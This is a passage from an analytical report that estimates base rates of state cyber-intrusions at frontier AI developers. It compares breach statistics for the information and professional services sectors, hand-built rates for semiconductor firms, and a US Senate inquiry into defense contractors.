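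IRIS uses "incident" more broadly than the DBIR uses "breach". It includes ransomware and intrusions, but also accidental disclosures, fraud, website defacement and unintentional system failures. Cyentia doesn't publish the motives behind incidents, and it notes that the public filings behind its data usually don't identify the attacker.

#### The missing firms

The 8.4% is also an upper estimate. Cyentia doesn't know how many organisations exist in the world, so it divides by the number in its incident database, which includes only firms with at least one recorded incident. Earlier editions also gave a lower estimate, but the 2025 edition doesn't. Cyentia argues that firms prone to future incidents have probably had one already, and that a cautious figure suits risk management better.

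Suppose a sector has 10,000 firms, of which 2,000 appear in the database and 168 have an incident this year. Cyentia's method gives 168/2,000, or 8.4%. Dividing by all 10,000 firms gives 1.7%. The first figure is reasonable for a firm with an incident on record, but it is too high for a firm picked at random from the sector.

This method also sets a minimum for the average. If a database covers 17 years and each firm in it had exactly one incident, the average is 1/17, or 5.9% a year, whether those firms are a tenth of the sector or nearly all of it. Cyentia's estimate for a typical firm rose from 2.5% in 2008 to 9.3% in 2024, and 5.9% is the midpoint of that range. The match is partly luck, since Zywave's records go back further than 2008 and some firms have many incidents. But it suggests that the level of Cyentia's probabilities depends heavily on the length of the record. The upward trend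 is more informative, because the length of the record can't produce it.

A smaller error in the opposite direction makes the most recent counts too low, because some incidents become public long after they happen. Cyentia's data seemed to show a fall in the last quarter of 2024, but the monitoring service Feedly found more than 3,500 incidents in that quarter, enough to make up the difference.

#### Two rankings of the same sectors

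Cyentia doesn't show a yearly probability for professional services, but in its chart of relative probabilities, information firms are at 1.55 times the median and professional services firms are at 1.50. The choice between the two sectors therefore hardly affects an estimate for incidents of all kinds.

The same chart gives manufacturing a relative probability of only 1.03. Yet manufacturing ranks first of eight sectors in the chart of yearly probabilities, and information ranks fourth, probably because the charts cover different periods. The yearly probabilities are for the latest 12 months. The relative probabilities update a chart from the 2022 edition. Cyentia doesn't state what period they cover, but its earlier editions used a fixed ten years.

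A sector with a recent surge can lead one chart and trail in the other. For example, a sector with a probability of 10% for nine years and then 8% has a ten-year average of 9.8%. Another with 4% for nine years and then 11% has an average of 4.7%, although it is now the riskier of the two. Cyentia also found that incidents per firm are well below their peak in the information sector and have been rising in manufacturing, which fits this explanation.

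Figures from the two charts shouldn't be multiplied. Multiplying the 9.3% for a typical firm by 1.55 gives 14.4%, much more than the 8.4% that Cyentia estimates for information firms. On current figures, the sector's rate is slightly below the typical firm's, not 55% above the median.

#### Multiplying the two datasets

We need to convert Cyentia's probability to an incident rate before multiplying by Verizon's espionage share. An 8.4% chance of at least one incident corresponds to a rate of −ln(1 − 0.084), or about 0.088 incidents per firm-year. For professional services, scaling the 8.4% by 1.50/1.55 gives roughly 8.1%, or a rate of about 0.085.

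| DBIR edition used for the share | Information | Professional services |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.012 | 0.005 |
| 2025 | 0.032 | 0.014 |
| 2026 | 0.014 | 0.004 |

The highest result is about seven times the lowest. For a dozen developers over five years, the results imply between 0.25 and 1.9 espionage events. Changing the edition affects the result about as much as changing the sector.

These products are useful mainly for showing how sensitive the answer is. They are too high because a share of breaches with known motives is applied to a rate of all incidents, including system failures. Cyentia's choice of firms pushes them up further. But Cyentia admits that it undercounts events that have no visible effects or that no law requires firms to disclose, and many espionage cases are probably of that kind. We don't know whether this undercount is larger than the upward errors.

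### How closely the sectors resemble AI developers

Professional services is an unusually mixed sector. Verizon's *Professional, Scientific and Technical Services (NAICS 54)* warns that industry codes are not always ideal for creating peer groups, particularly in this sector, because it includes both interior designers and nanotech companies. The sector also includes law firms, accountants and vets.

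An average over such different firms can hide a high risk for some of them. For example, if espionage accounts for 5% of the sector's breaches, and research laboratories suffer 10% of the sector's breaches but all of the espionage breaches, then espionage accounts for 50% of the laboratories' breaches. A frontier developer resembles research laboratories far more than it resembles interior designers, but two-digit data can't separate the two groups.

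The main reason to use the information sector is that it includes software publishers and cloud companies. Like AI developers, they own valuable source code, run services that anyone on the internet can reach, and hold data for many customers. A state may break into them to get at those customers, and may break into an AI developer for the same reason. In the 2025 DBIR, 27% of information sector breaches exposed data that Verizon classes as secrets. Secrets weren't among the four most common types of data taken from professional services firms.

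But the information sector is mixed too, since it includes newspapers, film studios, libraries and telephone companies. States may break into a telephone company to follow people's calls, which raises the sector's espionage share for a reason that has little to do with software. A local newspaper has less to steal than an AI developer and usually interests foreign governments less. Judged on valuable secrets and state interest, both sectors probably give rates that are too low for AI developers, with professional services further off.

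Neither dataset measures how well firms defend themselves. The information sector includes both some of the best-defended companies in the world and many small publishers with no security staff, so we can't tell how a developer's defenses compare with the average.

Disclosure is uneven as well. With new contributors from law enforcement and regulators, the 2024 edition recorded 243 information-sector breaches in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, against 97 in Northern America. Verizon attributes the difference to data protection regulation. Such rules cover personal data, so a developer might have no duty under them to report a theft of model weights alone, which is the theft that matters most. Similar thefts at software companies may be missing from the record for the same reason.

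An analyst who has to pick one of these sectors should use the information sector and report the result for professional services as a check. Software publishers and cloud hosts alone would be a better reference class, but none of the four datasets provides industry codes narrow enough to isolate them.

### Firm size as a rival to sector

An analyst could also ignore industry and choose firms of similar size. In IRIS, size makes more difference than sector. The probability of at least one incident ranges across sectors from 0.62 times the median (utilities) to 1.60 times (education), a 2.6-fold gap. By revenue, the gap is almost sixfold.

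| Annual revenue | Probability relative to the median |
|---|---|
| Less than $10 million | 0.60 |
| $10 million to $100 million | 0.67 |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 0.80 |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 1.20 |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | 2.49 |
| More than $100 billion | 3.46 |

Most of the effect of revenue is at the top of the range. Moving from the third revenue band to the fourth raises the probability of a breach by half, about as much as moving from manufacturing to information. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are all in the highest band, so the choice between size and sector matters a great deal for their laboratories.

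The true gap may be far larger, because the table again leaves out firms with no recorded incidents, and most of those are small. Elsewhere in IRIS, Cyentia compares incidents with the total number of firms in each revenue band, using counts from the business data company Dun & Bradstreet. The largest firms score 620 and the smallest 0.53, a gap of more than a thousandfold. These figures make sense as a band's share of incidents divided by its share of firms. Cyentia describes the 0.53 as incidents per firm, but that would mean millions of incidents at small businesses, far more than its database contains. Large companies also get more press attention and file more public documents, so some of the gap exists because their incidents are more likely to be recorded.

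Insurers have a better denominator, since they know how many policies they have sold. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* gives figures from the insurer Coalition. Firms with revenue above $100 million had a claims frequency of 5.72%, compared with 1.21% for firms below $25 million. Materials companies had the highest frequency of any industry, at 2.37%, which is less than half the frequency for firms above $100 million.

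The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. The *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026), from the insurer Chubb, shows that large firms in Europe and the UK made 5.39 claims per 100 policies in 2020, while the smallest firms made 1.58. By 2025 the gap had almost closed, with rates of 1.75 and 1.53. Large and mid-sized firms in the region had much lower rates than their American counterparts, while small firms had similar ones. Cyentia also finds that the gap is narrowing. It estimates that since 2008 the yearly probability of an incident has more than doubled for firms with revenue below $100 million and fallen for those above $100 billion, by a third in one part of the study and by half in another.

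Revenue is also a doubtful measure of size for an AI developer. A large retailer has many thousands of employees, shops and suppliers, each of which gives intruders a possible way in. A developer with the same revenue may have a small fraction of the staff. It would fall in a high size band by revenue but a much lower one by headcount, the measure Verizon uses.

All of these comparisons cover incidents or claims of every kind, and crime dominates both. The sector probably matters more for espionage. In the 2026 DBIR, the espionage share ranges from 0% in wholesale trade and real estate to 71% in utilities, a much wider spread than the one between sectors in IRIS. Utilities also have the lowest overall probability in Cyentia's chart, so a class chosen to match the frequency of all incidents could give a badly wrong estimate for espionage.

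Size affects the mix of attacks too. In the 2025 edition, ransomware was involved in 88% of breaches at small and medium-sized businesses but 39% at larger organisations. An analyst would therefore want to match on both size and sector. But Cyentia doesn't publish probabilities for combinations of the two, and multiplying 3.46 by 1.55 would count some of the same effect twice if large firms are more common in the information sector. Verizon also doesn't publish how many of its recorded breaches at large information firms were espionage.

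## Test semiconductor firms

Leading semiconductor firms resemble frontier AI developers more than the average information firm does, because they hold costly technical secrets that rival states want. The public datasets don't give a breach rate for them, so an analyst has to build this reference class by hand from individual cases. The cases below give from 0 to 0.035 recorded state intrusions per firm-year, depending mostly on which firms are included.

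### What chip firms have in common with AI developers

A few companies lead each stage of designing and making advanced chips. They spend billions of dollars on research, and much of what they learn ends up in files that an intruder can copy. Export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to certain countries, give those countries another reason to steal what they can't buy. The security company Proofpoint writes in *Phish and Chips* that Chinese spying on Taiwan's chip industry probably reflects China's aim of making its own chips, which US and Taiwanese export controls have made more urgent.

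Spies also seem to pick out market leaders. C.K. Chen of the Taiwanese security company CyCraft told the news site CyberScoop that a group that broke into several chip firms attacks the top vendor in a market segment, then its subsidiaries, competitors, partners and suppliers (Lyngaas, 2020). Frontier AI developers are the top vendors in their market, so a group that works this way would probably start with them.

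### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike AI developers, chip makers have factories to defend. CyCraft's *Chimera APT Threat Report* says that Taiwanese chip firms have put more emphasis on securing factory equipment than on securing ordinary computers. Many firms isolate the factory network, but malware that gets in can spread quickly. In 2018 the WannaCry ransomware forced some plants at TSMC, the largest contract chip maker, offline for a day and caused $256 million of damage. Factory machines also tend to stay in service for many years with software that is hard to update. If defending factories draws money away from protecting office computers, where the design files are, chip firms' intrusion rate will be too high an estimate for an AI developer.

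Chip makers also depend on many suppliers. Separate companies may design, manufacture, package and test a single chip, and several of them need some of the technical files. In the 2026 DBIR, third parties were involved in 61% of manufacturing breaches, compared with 48% of breaches overall. An AI developer relies on cloud companies, but it can keep its weights on a small number of servers. This difference also makes the borrowed rate too high.

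The value of the stolen files has the opposite effect. Making a chip from a stolen design takes suitable factories and much know-how that engineers have never written down, whereas copied model weights run at once on suitable hardware. SC Media reports that NXP, a Dutch chip maker that lost designs to hackers, didn't notify the public because it saw little risk that anyone would use the data to copy its products. NXP had an interest in playing down the theft, and a rival can learn from a design without copying it. But a state would gain more from a frontier model's weights than from a chip design, so it may try harder to get them. The difference in value is smaller for research secrets, since a stolen training method also takes skill to use.

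### Chip makers inside the manufacturing sector

Chip makers have their own NAICS code, 334413, but Verizon and the Cyentia Institute publish results only for manufacturing as a whole (NAICS 31–33), which also includes bakeries, sawmills and furniture makers. A company that designs chips and pays others to make them may not be in that sector.

The espionage share of manufacturing breaches was 3% in the 2024 DBIR, 20% in the 2025 edition and 15% in the 2026 edition. Although the share fell between the last two editions, the number of espionage breaches did not, because the total number of breaches rose.

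| Edition | Breaches | Espionage share | Implied espionage breaches | Implied other breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1,607 | 20% | 321 | 1,286 |
| 2026 | 2,713 | 15% | 407 | 2,306 |

The number of espionage breaches rose by 27%, but their share of all breaches fell by a quarter because other breaches rose by 79%. Verizon attributes the sector's increase in breaches largely to ransomware. An analyst who used the share to measure espionage risk would have lowered the estimate in a year when recorded espionage increased.

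These counts assume that Verizon knew the motive for every breach. If it knew 80% of the motives in the 2025 edition and 60% in the 2026 edition, the count would fall slightly, from 257 to 244. Espionage breaches rose only if the proportion of known motives fell by less than about a fifth.

Most of the drop in espionage's share came from breaches with both financial and espionage motives. In both editions, 87% of manufacturing breaches had a financial motive. The only other motive Verizon lists for the sector is espionage, so nearly all of the remaining 13% must be pure espionage. Breaches with both motives therefore fell from about 7% of the total to about 2%, while pure espionage stayed at about 13% of a much larger total.

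The earlier jump from 3% to 20% is harder to interpret, because it coincided with the change in Verizon's contributors.

The Cyentia Institute estimates that a typical manufacturing firm has an 11.2% chance of at least one incident of any kind in the next 12 months, up from about 2% fifteen years earlier. As with the information sector, this is an upper estimate. It is equivalent to about 0.119 incidents per firm-year. Multiplying this rate by the three espionage shares gives 0.004, 0.024 and 0.018 espionage events per firm-year, so the estimate varies almost sevenfold depending on the edition used.

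Even a reliable breach rate for manufacturing would be of little help in estimating the rate for a leading chip designer. More than 90% of the breached manufacturers in the 2025 DBIR had fewer than 1,000 employees, while NXP had 29,400 employees and revenue of $8.9 billion, according to its *2019 IFRS Statutory Annual Report*. The stolen data also differ. In the 2026 DBIR, secrets were not among the four most common types of data taken from manufacturers, so at most 17% of the breaches can have involved them.

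There are also too few chip firms to affect the sector's figures much. Suppose 1% of the 2,713 breaches in the 2026 edition, or about 27, were at chip firms. If spies carried out all 27, the sector's espionage share would be one percentage point higher than if they carried out none. An espionage share of 15% for manufacturing is therefore compatible with almost any share for chip firms.

### Break-ins by the Chimera group

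Named cases avoid this problem. Most of the documented ones involve a group that CyCraft calls Chimera. CyCraft investigated the group's intrusions at Taiwanese chip firms in 2018 and 2019 and analysed two closely, without naming the victims. It published a shorter account as *Taiwan High-Tech Ecosystem Targeted by Foreign APT Group*. An APT, or "advanced persistent threat", is a skilled group that tries to stay in a network for a long time. Lyngaas reports that Chimera targeted at least seven chip firms. In 2023 the Dutch newspaper NRC revealed that the group had also breached NXP, a story that Innovation Origins summarises.

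| Victim | Period | Time to discovery | What the intruders took | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, a Taiwanese chip firm | 9–10 December 2019 | Less than a day | Password data | CyCraft: suspected China-based group |
| Case B, a Taiwanese chip firm | October 2018 to November 2019 | About 13 months | Chip documents, software development kits and source code | CyCraft: suspected China-based group |
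| NXP | Late 2017 to early 2020 | More than two years | Chip designs and mailboxes | AIVD, a Dutch intelligence service: group linked to China |

The firm in Case A already paid CyCraft to monitor its network. CyCraft spotted the intruders soon after they arrived and let them stay for a while to study their methods. The intruders still got into 15 computers and six user accounts. The firm in Case B had no such service. Its staff noticed odd activity in November 2019 while upgrading the network, and CyCraft then found 24 affected computers. CyCraft's two accounts differ by a month on when this intrusion began, but in both it lasted more than a year.

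*Chinese hackers siphoned data from NXP's network for two years* (van Gerven) reports that NXP learned of its breach through an investigation at another company. The security company Fox-IT was investigating a similar attack on the airline Transavia, a subsidiary of KLM, when it noticed connections coming from NXP's internet addresses. The hackers had got into NXP using account details from earlier leaks at services such as LinkedIn and Facebook. NXP mentioned the breach in its annual reports for 2020 and 2021, saying it had caused no material damage. NRC's article on the breach appeared almost four years after the discovery and about six years after the break-in.

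The evidence of government involvement is stronger for NXP than for the Taiwanese firms. CyCraft thought the motive for the Taiwanese intrusions probably lay with competitors, or possibly with states. MITRE, an American non-profit, describes the group as suspected to be based in China in its entry on *Chimera* (2020). The Council on Foreign Relations, in *Targeting of Dutch chipmaker NXP* (2023), names China as the suspected sponsor. Counting the Taiwanese cases as state intrusions means accepting that the group worked for a state there too.

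The group also may not have got into all seven Taiwanese firms. Lyngaas writes that the hackers "went after" them, which could include failed attempts, while Innovation Origins describes all seven as victims. CyCraft says it found the group's malware at chip firms besides the two it analysed, but doesn't say how many. The rates below count all seven as intrusions, which may be too many.

### Attempts, criminals and insiders

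Many reports of spying on chip firms describe attempts, which belong in a count of attacks but not in a breach rate. Proofpoint observed three Chinese state-sponsored groups sending phishing emails to Taiwan's chip industry between March and June 2025. One group posed as a graduate student looking for a job and wrote to recruiters from hacked university accounts. Another tried to steal login details from a chip company it had already targeted in November 2024. The third wrote to analysts at investment firms who follow the industry.

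Proofpoint doesn't name any chip firm that the groups breached or report any theft from one. It did see one group, which wrote to investment analysts, explore its targets' systems, but those victims weren't chip firms. These campaigns therefore add nothing to the count, although they suggest that future rates may be higher than past ones. Before March 2025, Proofpoint had seen only sporadic targeting of the industry. Its researcher Mark Kelly said the hackers were also targeting organisations that his team had never seen targeted before, according to The Japan Times (2025).

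In 2026, hackers did breach targets in the semiconductor, defense and civil society sectors using AI agents, according to Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026). Unit 42 is the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The hackers ran 25 operations in August and September against at least 19 organisations, though Unit 42 couldn't match every operation to a target, as EconoTimes notes in *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026).

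The hackers accessed or took data from 10 of the 19 organisations. *China-nexus actor uses AI tool in campaign targeting US defense, semiconductor industries* (Jones, 2026) describes the group as having suspected links to China, but doesn't say how many of the 10 were chip firms. The number could be from one to eight if each sector had at least one victim. Without names, an analyst can't tell whether the victims belong on a list of leading firms, so the rates below exclude this campaign.

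Other breaches don't count because the reports don't link them to a state. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Advantest Discloses Data Breach Months After Ransomware Attack* that hackers stole personal information from the Japanese chip-testing company Advantest in February 2026. Ransomware attacks are normally done for profit, and the article gives no sign that a government was involved. NXP had another breach in September 2023, which it closed within three days. Innovation Origins doesn't say who was responsible.

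The count also excludes theft by insiders. Tom's Hardware reports in *Belgian-Chinese semiconductor researcher arrested over alleged GaN trade-secret theft* that prosecutors suspect insiders at the Belgian chip company BelGaN of passing its technology to China before the company collapsed. If they are right, China got the secrets without needing to break into a network. An analyst who wants the total risk of losing secrets should estimate insider theft separately.

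### A hand-built rate

We need a list of firms and a period to turn the cases into a rate. We use the ten years from 2016 to 2025 and four possible lists.

The shortest list has ten global leaders: AMD, ASML, Broadcom, Intel, Micron, Nvidia, Qualcomm, Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC. A list of 20 adds Analog Devices, Applied Materials, Infineon, Lam Research, Marvell, MediaTek, NXP, Renesas, STMicroelectronics and Texas Instruments. The other two lists are hypothetical, because CyCraft's victims are anonymous. One adds 40 smaller firms to the 20 leaders, and the other consists of 20 Taiwanese firms. We assume that both include all seven Taiwanese victims and that none of the seven is among the 20 leaders.

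| List | Firm-years | State intrusions in the cases above | Rate per firm-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 global leaders | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 global leaders | 200 | 1 | 0.005 |
| 60 firms worldwide | 600 | 8 | 0.013 |
| 20 Taiwanese firms | 200 | 7 | 0.035 |

At these rates, a dozen AI developers would have between 0 and 2.1 recorded state intrusions over five years. The ten leaders' true rate could be as high as 0.03 per firm-year, since that rate would still leave a 5% chance of finding no intrusions in 100 firm-years.

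The rates for the leaders could be too low, because the seven Taiwanese victims are anonymous. TSMC and MediaTek are both Taiwanese, and CyCraft's account doesn't rule them out. If TSMC were one of the seven, the rate for the ten leaders would be 0.01. If both companies were, the rate for the 20 leaders would triple to 0.015.

The definition of an intrusion matters just as much, and the cases above aren't a complete record. In 2020, Intel and Nvidia learned that they had installed a SolarWinds software update in which Russian spies had hidden a backdoor. Neither company reported any sign that the spies had gone further. The ten leaders have two intrusions in 100 firm-years, or 0.02 per firm-year, if a hidden backdoor counts as an intrusion, but still none if data must be stolen.

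NXP suffered one break-in, but the hackers were in its network during four calendar years, from 2017 to 2020. The 20 leaders therefore had 0.005 new intrusions per firm-year, while a state's hackers were present in 2% of their firm-years. The rate of new intrusions is the right input for a model that multiplies attempts by the chance of success. The 2% is more useful for estimating the chance that an intruder is already in a developer's network when it finishes training a model.

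The rate also depends on the period chosen. All eight counted intrusions began between 2017 and 2019. Counting only the four years from 2017 to 2020 would make every rate in the table two and a half times as high, but choosing those years because they contain the cases would bias the result. But the records for later years are probably incomplete. If every intrusion took about six years to become public, as NXP's did, most of those that began after 2020 would not yet be publicly known. Only about half of the ten-year period would then have complete records, and the rate for the 20 leaders would be closer to 0.01.

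An ordinary margin of error would miss most of this uncertainty because it treats the eight intrusions as independent, when a single group, Chimera, carried out all of them. For the 60-firm list, it gives a 95% range of about 0.006 to 0.026. The count would have been zero if Chimera had chosen another industry, and it might have doubled if a second group had shared Chimera's interests.

An analyst should therefore fix the list before looking for intrusions, using a rule such as the 20 largest chip firms by revenue at the start of the period. Adding firms after reading about their breaches raises the estimated rate. A list of only the eight known victims would give 0.1 intrusions per firm-year. The 20 global leaders are the closest match to frontier AI developers, since they are large and have secrets that states want. But their rate of 0.005 depends on one intrusion, which might still be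 unknown if Fox-IT hadn't been investigating an airline.

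## Test defense contractors

Defense contractors have the highest rate of state intrusions of the classes tested so far, at about 0.25 per firm-year. This estimate comes from a US Senate inquiry into about 80 firms that helped the military move troops and supplies in 2012 and 2013. The rate is uncertain even for those firms, because different records of their intrusions give rates from 0.025 to about 2. Later official figures count attempts, incident reports or rule violations, so they can't replace the Senate estimate.

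### Why contractors are an attractive class

Governments clearly want what defense contractors hold, because a stolen design can help them copy a rival's weapon or defeat it. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into Cyber Intrusions Affecting U.S. Transportation Command Contractors* (2014) quotes the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, on the "staggering losses" of design information that the military and its contractors had suffered. Contractors must report many intrusions to the government, so their record should be more complete than that of chip firms, which can often keep design thefts quiet.

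The drawback of this class is that it groups firms by customer, whatever their industry. In *Securing the Defense Ecosystem*, Terry Kalka quotes the Department of Defense's definition, which covers organizations that research, design, make, deliver or maintain military systems or their parts, and those that supply software and other critical services. Kalka runs the office in the department's Cyber Crime Center that receives contractors' incident reports, and his partners range from weapons manufacturers to university research centers.

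Breach databases that sort victims by NAICS code spread defense contractors across sectors. An aircraft maker goes into manufacturing, a software supplier into information, an engineering consultancy into professional services and an airline into transportation. Neither the DBIR nor IRIS has a category for defense contractors. The class also overlaps with the other reference classes, since a chip maker with a military contract is also a defense contractor.

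### The Transportation Command inquiry

US Transportation Command relies heavily on private companies to move the American military's people and equipment. In 2010 it began adding a clause to its contracts that required firms to report certain intrusions. The clause covered more than 80 firms, but by August 2013 they had sent the command only two reports. The Senate Armed Services Committee wanted to know what intrusions the command was missing.

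The committee first questioned 11 of the firms about intrusions between January and June 2013. Six were airlines, three were shipping companies and two provided IT support. Eight said they knew of no intrusion. The other three reported 32, including one from August 2013. One IT company had suffered 24, and the other IT company and an airline four each. The FBI or the Department of Defense linked 11 of the 32 to an advanced persistent threat (APT), a hacking group that often works for a government. The committee lists China as the source of all 11 intrusions.

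The committee also gave the FBI a list of 79 firms subject to the clause. In the year from June 2012, the FBI had warned 16 of them about 20 intrusions or other events. An event could be a case where nobody had confirmed a successful break-in but the FBI thought the firm should know about it. The FBI linked 15 of the 20 to an APT, again from China, and nine of those 15 were successful intrusions.

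The committee combined the two searches and reported about 50 intrusions or other events in the year from June 2012. At least 20 of them were successful and state-linked, and the command knew of two of those. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *SASC investigation finds Chinese intrusions into key defense contractors*, 11 of the 20 came from the survey and nine from government records.

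Some intrusions went unreported partly because of how contractors read the clause. The command wanted them to report any intrusion into a system that held or carried military data. One airline thought it only had to report intrusions that affected the data, for example by theft or corruption. The IT company with 24 intrusions had the clause in its contract only as an option, which the command had never exercised. The other IT company thought the clause covered only a single network that a subcontractor ran. Even under the command's reading, a firm didn't have to report an intrusion into a purely commercial network, however deep the intruders got.

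### From 20 intrusions to a yearly rate

Dividing 20 intrusions by 80 firms gives 0.25 state intrusions per firm-year. The committee wrote "at least" 20, so the count is a minimum. At this rate, a dozen AI developers would suffer 15 state intrusions over five years, compared with 0 to 2.1 at the rates for chip firms.

A rate of 0.25 implies a 22% chance of at least one intrusion in a year if intrusions are independent, but these were clustered. The 11 in the survey hit at most three firms. The FBI's nine hit at least five, because only four firms on its list had two events and none had more. Together, the 20 intrusions hit between five and 12 firms, depending on how much the two groups of victims overlap. So between 6% and 15% of firms had a known state intrusion, well below 22%.

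Intrusions can also cluster across firms. Dark Reading, a security news site, quotes two researchers at the security company FireEye who had seen spies look for information about one project at several companies. This clustering makes 20 intrusions weaker evidence than 20 independent ones would be, as with Chimera's break-ins at chip firms.

#### Possible double counting

The 20 may include the same intrusion twice. According to the committee, the command knew of one intrusion among the 11 and one among the nine, and had learned of each from the contractor. But it had received only two reports from contractors, and one concerned an affiliated company outside the list of 79. The other, from an airline, probably accounts for the known intrusion in both groups. According to the inquiry's introduction, the command knew of only one intrusion, although the summary puts the number at two.

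The overlap could be larger, but it can't exceed six of the FBI's nine events, because only three surveyed firms had intrusions and the FBI recorded at most two events at any firm. There were therefore at least 14 separate intrusions, or 0.18 per firm-year.

The total could also be too low, because it leaves out the Cyber Crime Center's records. The center knew of eight successful intrusions that it thought were probably state-linked, but it couldn't tell which were already on the FBI's list. If none were, the total would be 28, or 0.35 per firm-year.

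#### The rate depends on who was looking

The inquiry contains several partial records of the same contractors, and each gives its own rate.

| Record | State-linked intrusions | Firm-years | Rate per firm-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to the command | 2 | 80 | 0.025 |
| FBI records | 9 | 79 | 0.11 |
| Committee's total | 20 | 80 | 0.25 |
| Members of the Cyber Crime Center's voluntary program | 8 | 9 | 0.9 |
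| Survey of 11 firms | 11 | About 5 | About 2 |

The survey covers about five firm-years because it asked 11 firms about slightly more than five months. Its rate is unreliable because at least three of the 11 state-linked intrusions, and possibly most of them, were at the IT company with 24 intrusions. The members of the voluntary program aren't a random sample, since firms that join a program for sharing information about attacks probably have more to protect and look harder for intruders. Six of the nine members had a successful intrusion during the year, while the FBI had warned at most ten of the other 70 firms about an event of any kind.

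An analyst who had only the command's files would have calculated 0.025, which is within the range of 0 to 0.035 that public cases gave for chip firms. The large gap between chip firms and defense contractors may therefore come mostly from how thoroughly people searched for intrusions. The Senate inquiry has a clear advantage over the hand-built list of chip firms because the committee started with a list of companies and then looked for intrusions, so it didn't choose the firms because they were victims.

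### State-linked shares and the reporting fraction

In the inquiry, 20 of about 50 intrusions and events (40%) were state-linked, as were 11 of the 32 in the survey (34%). Both shares are more than twice the 16% espionage share of information-sector breaches in the 2026 DBIR, but the committee classified intrusions by attacker, while the DBIR's espionage share classifies breaches by motive.

The 40% is also flawed because its numerator includes only successful intrusions, while its denominator also includes unconfirmed events. In the FBI's records alone, 15 of 20 events (75%) were state-linked. That is probably too high for contractors in general, because the FBI's investigations are more likely to uncover foreign spies than ordinary fraud. The 34% avoids both problems, but three-quarters of the intrusions it is based on happened at one company.

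The command knew of two of the 20 state-linked intrusions, so the fraction reported to this one customer was 10%. Some part of the government knew of nearly all 20, and the Air Force's investigators knew of 11 of the FBI's 15 state-linked events. It would therefore be wrong to treat 10% as the probability that a public dataset records an intrusion and multiply the dataset's rate by ten. Low reporting can also distort the shares of intrusions attributed to spies and to criminals, if firms report one group more often than the other.

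### What the inquiry can't show

Most of the surveyed firms were airlines and shipping companies. China's military had a particular reason to break into them, since disrupting American transport could slow a wartime deployment. That motive hardly applies to an AI developer. But the two IT companies suffered 28 of the 32 intrusions in the survey, and eight of the 16 firms that the FBI warned provided technical services or other support. These firms are more like AI developers than airlines are, so 0.25 may be too low for the most relevant firms. We can't calculate a separate rate for them because the committee doesn't say how many of the 79 firms were of this type.

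As the committee also points out, the eight firms that knew of no intrusion can't be counted as firms without one. More recently, the DoD Cyber Crime Center's *Myte Byte* (2026) reported that a state-linked group had been exploiting an undisclosed flaw in Cisco networking equipment since 2023. Contractors use this equipment widely, but the center's bulletin on the flaw dates from March 2026. A contractor breached through the flaw could have truthfully said in 2025 that it knew of no intrusion.

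The data are also more than a decade old. Attackers have better tools now, and contractors face stricter security rules, so we don't know whether today's rate is higher or lower. State hackers still breach contractors. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, mentions in *DOD Cybersecurity* (2022) that Chinese hackers breached five American defense and technology firms in late 2021. *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, November 2026) covers another break-in. But reports like these don't list the firms that escaped, so we can't use them to update the rate.

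### Reporting rules since the inquiry

The rules are now much broader than the command's clause. The Department of Defense (2015) made contractors report cyber incidents that harm or could harm sensitive but unclassified defense information, the contractor's systems that hold it, or the contractor's ability to provide support that military operations depend on.

According to Kalka's slides, most defense contracts now contain the clause that imposes this duty. A contractor must send a first report within 72 hours of discovering an incident, and must keep the affected disks and other media for 90 days in case the department wants to examine them. Cleared contractors, which are approved to handle classified information, must also promptly report actual, probable or possible espionage on both classified and unclassified systems.

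Because a *potential* effect is enough, the rules produce a count of incidents, not of breaches.

Firms often miss the deadline. GAO estimated that 51% of mandatory reports from 2015 to 2021 arrived more than four days after discovery, and 20% arrived more than 20 days after. Officials at the Cyber Crime Center told GAO that they generally cared more about completeness than speed, and that firms often know little in the first three days. But only 11% of the reports included a follow-up, so firms probably never supplied much of the missing information.

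### What the newer official figures count

No figure published since the inquiry counts state intrusions. GAO's 2022 audit counts incident reports, and GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) counts violations of security rules. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees cleared contractors, counts suspicious contacts in *Targeting U.S. Technologies*. Later totals for those contacts appear in HSToday and in ALXnow's *Federal security chief warns of rising threats at Alexandria conference* (2025). The DoD Cyber Crime Center's *DC3 Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts the center's own output.

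| Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| DCSA | 6,026 in fiscal year 2018 | Suspected attempts, after screening |
| HSToday | Nearly 24,000 in fiscal year 2021 | Reports of suspicious contacts, before screening |
| ALXnow | More than 32,000 in 2024, with 3,000 to 4,000 considered serious | Reports of suspicious contacts, before and after screening |
| GAO | More than 1,500 mandatory and 4,371 voluntary reports, 2015–2021 | Incidents, including failed attacks |
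| GAO | 815 in fiscal year 2025 | Violations that could expose classified information |
| DoD Cyber Crime Center | 1,296 in 2025 | Reports on threats that the center produced |

#### Suspicious contacts

DCSA counts attempts. For 2018, it included a report if there was at least an even chance that someone had tried to get unauthorised access to sensitive information or technology, or to compromise an employee. The attempt didn't have to involve a computer. A large contractor can also have many facilities, so the number of facilities isn't the number of firms.

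The 2018 figure is a count after screening and the 2021 figure is a count before it, so the apparent fourfold increase between them is unreliable. The screened figures for 2018 and 2024 suggest a fall, but that comparison is also unreliable because the screening itself seems to vary. The head of DCSA described 9% to 13% of a year's reports as serious, while another official quoted in Air University's *Agency protects DoD classified work from adversaries* said that 4,000 or 5,000 out of 30,000, or 13% to 17%, were credible.

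DCSA oversees about 13,000 facilities, so 3,000 to 4,000 serious contacts a year work out to 0.23 to 0.31 per facility. The Senate inquiry's rate of 0.25 falls in this range by coincidence. The DCSA range does not confirm it, because it covers suspected attempts of every kind, while the Senate rate covers only successful intrusions.

#### Incident reports

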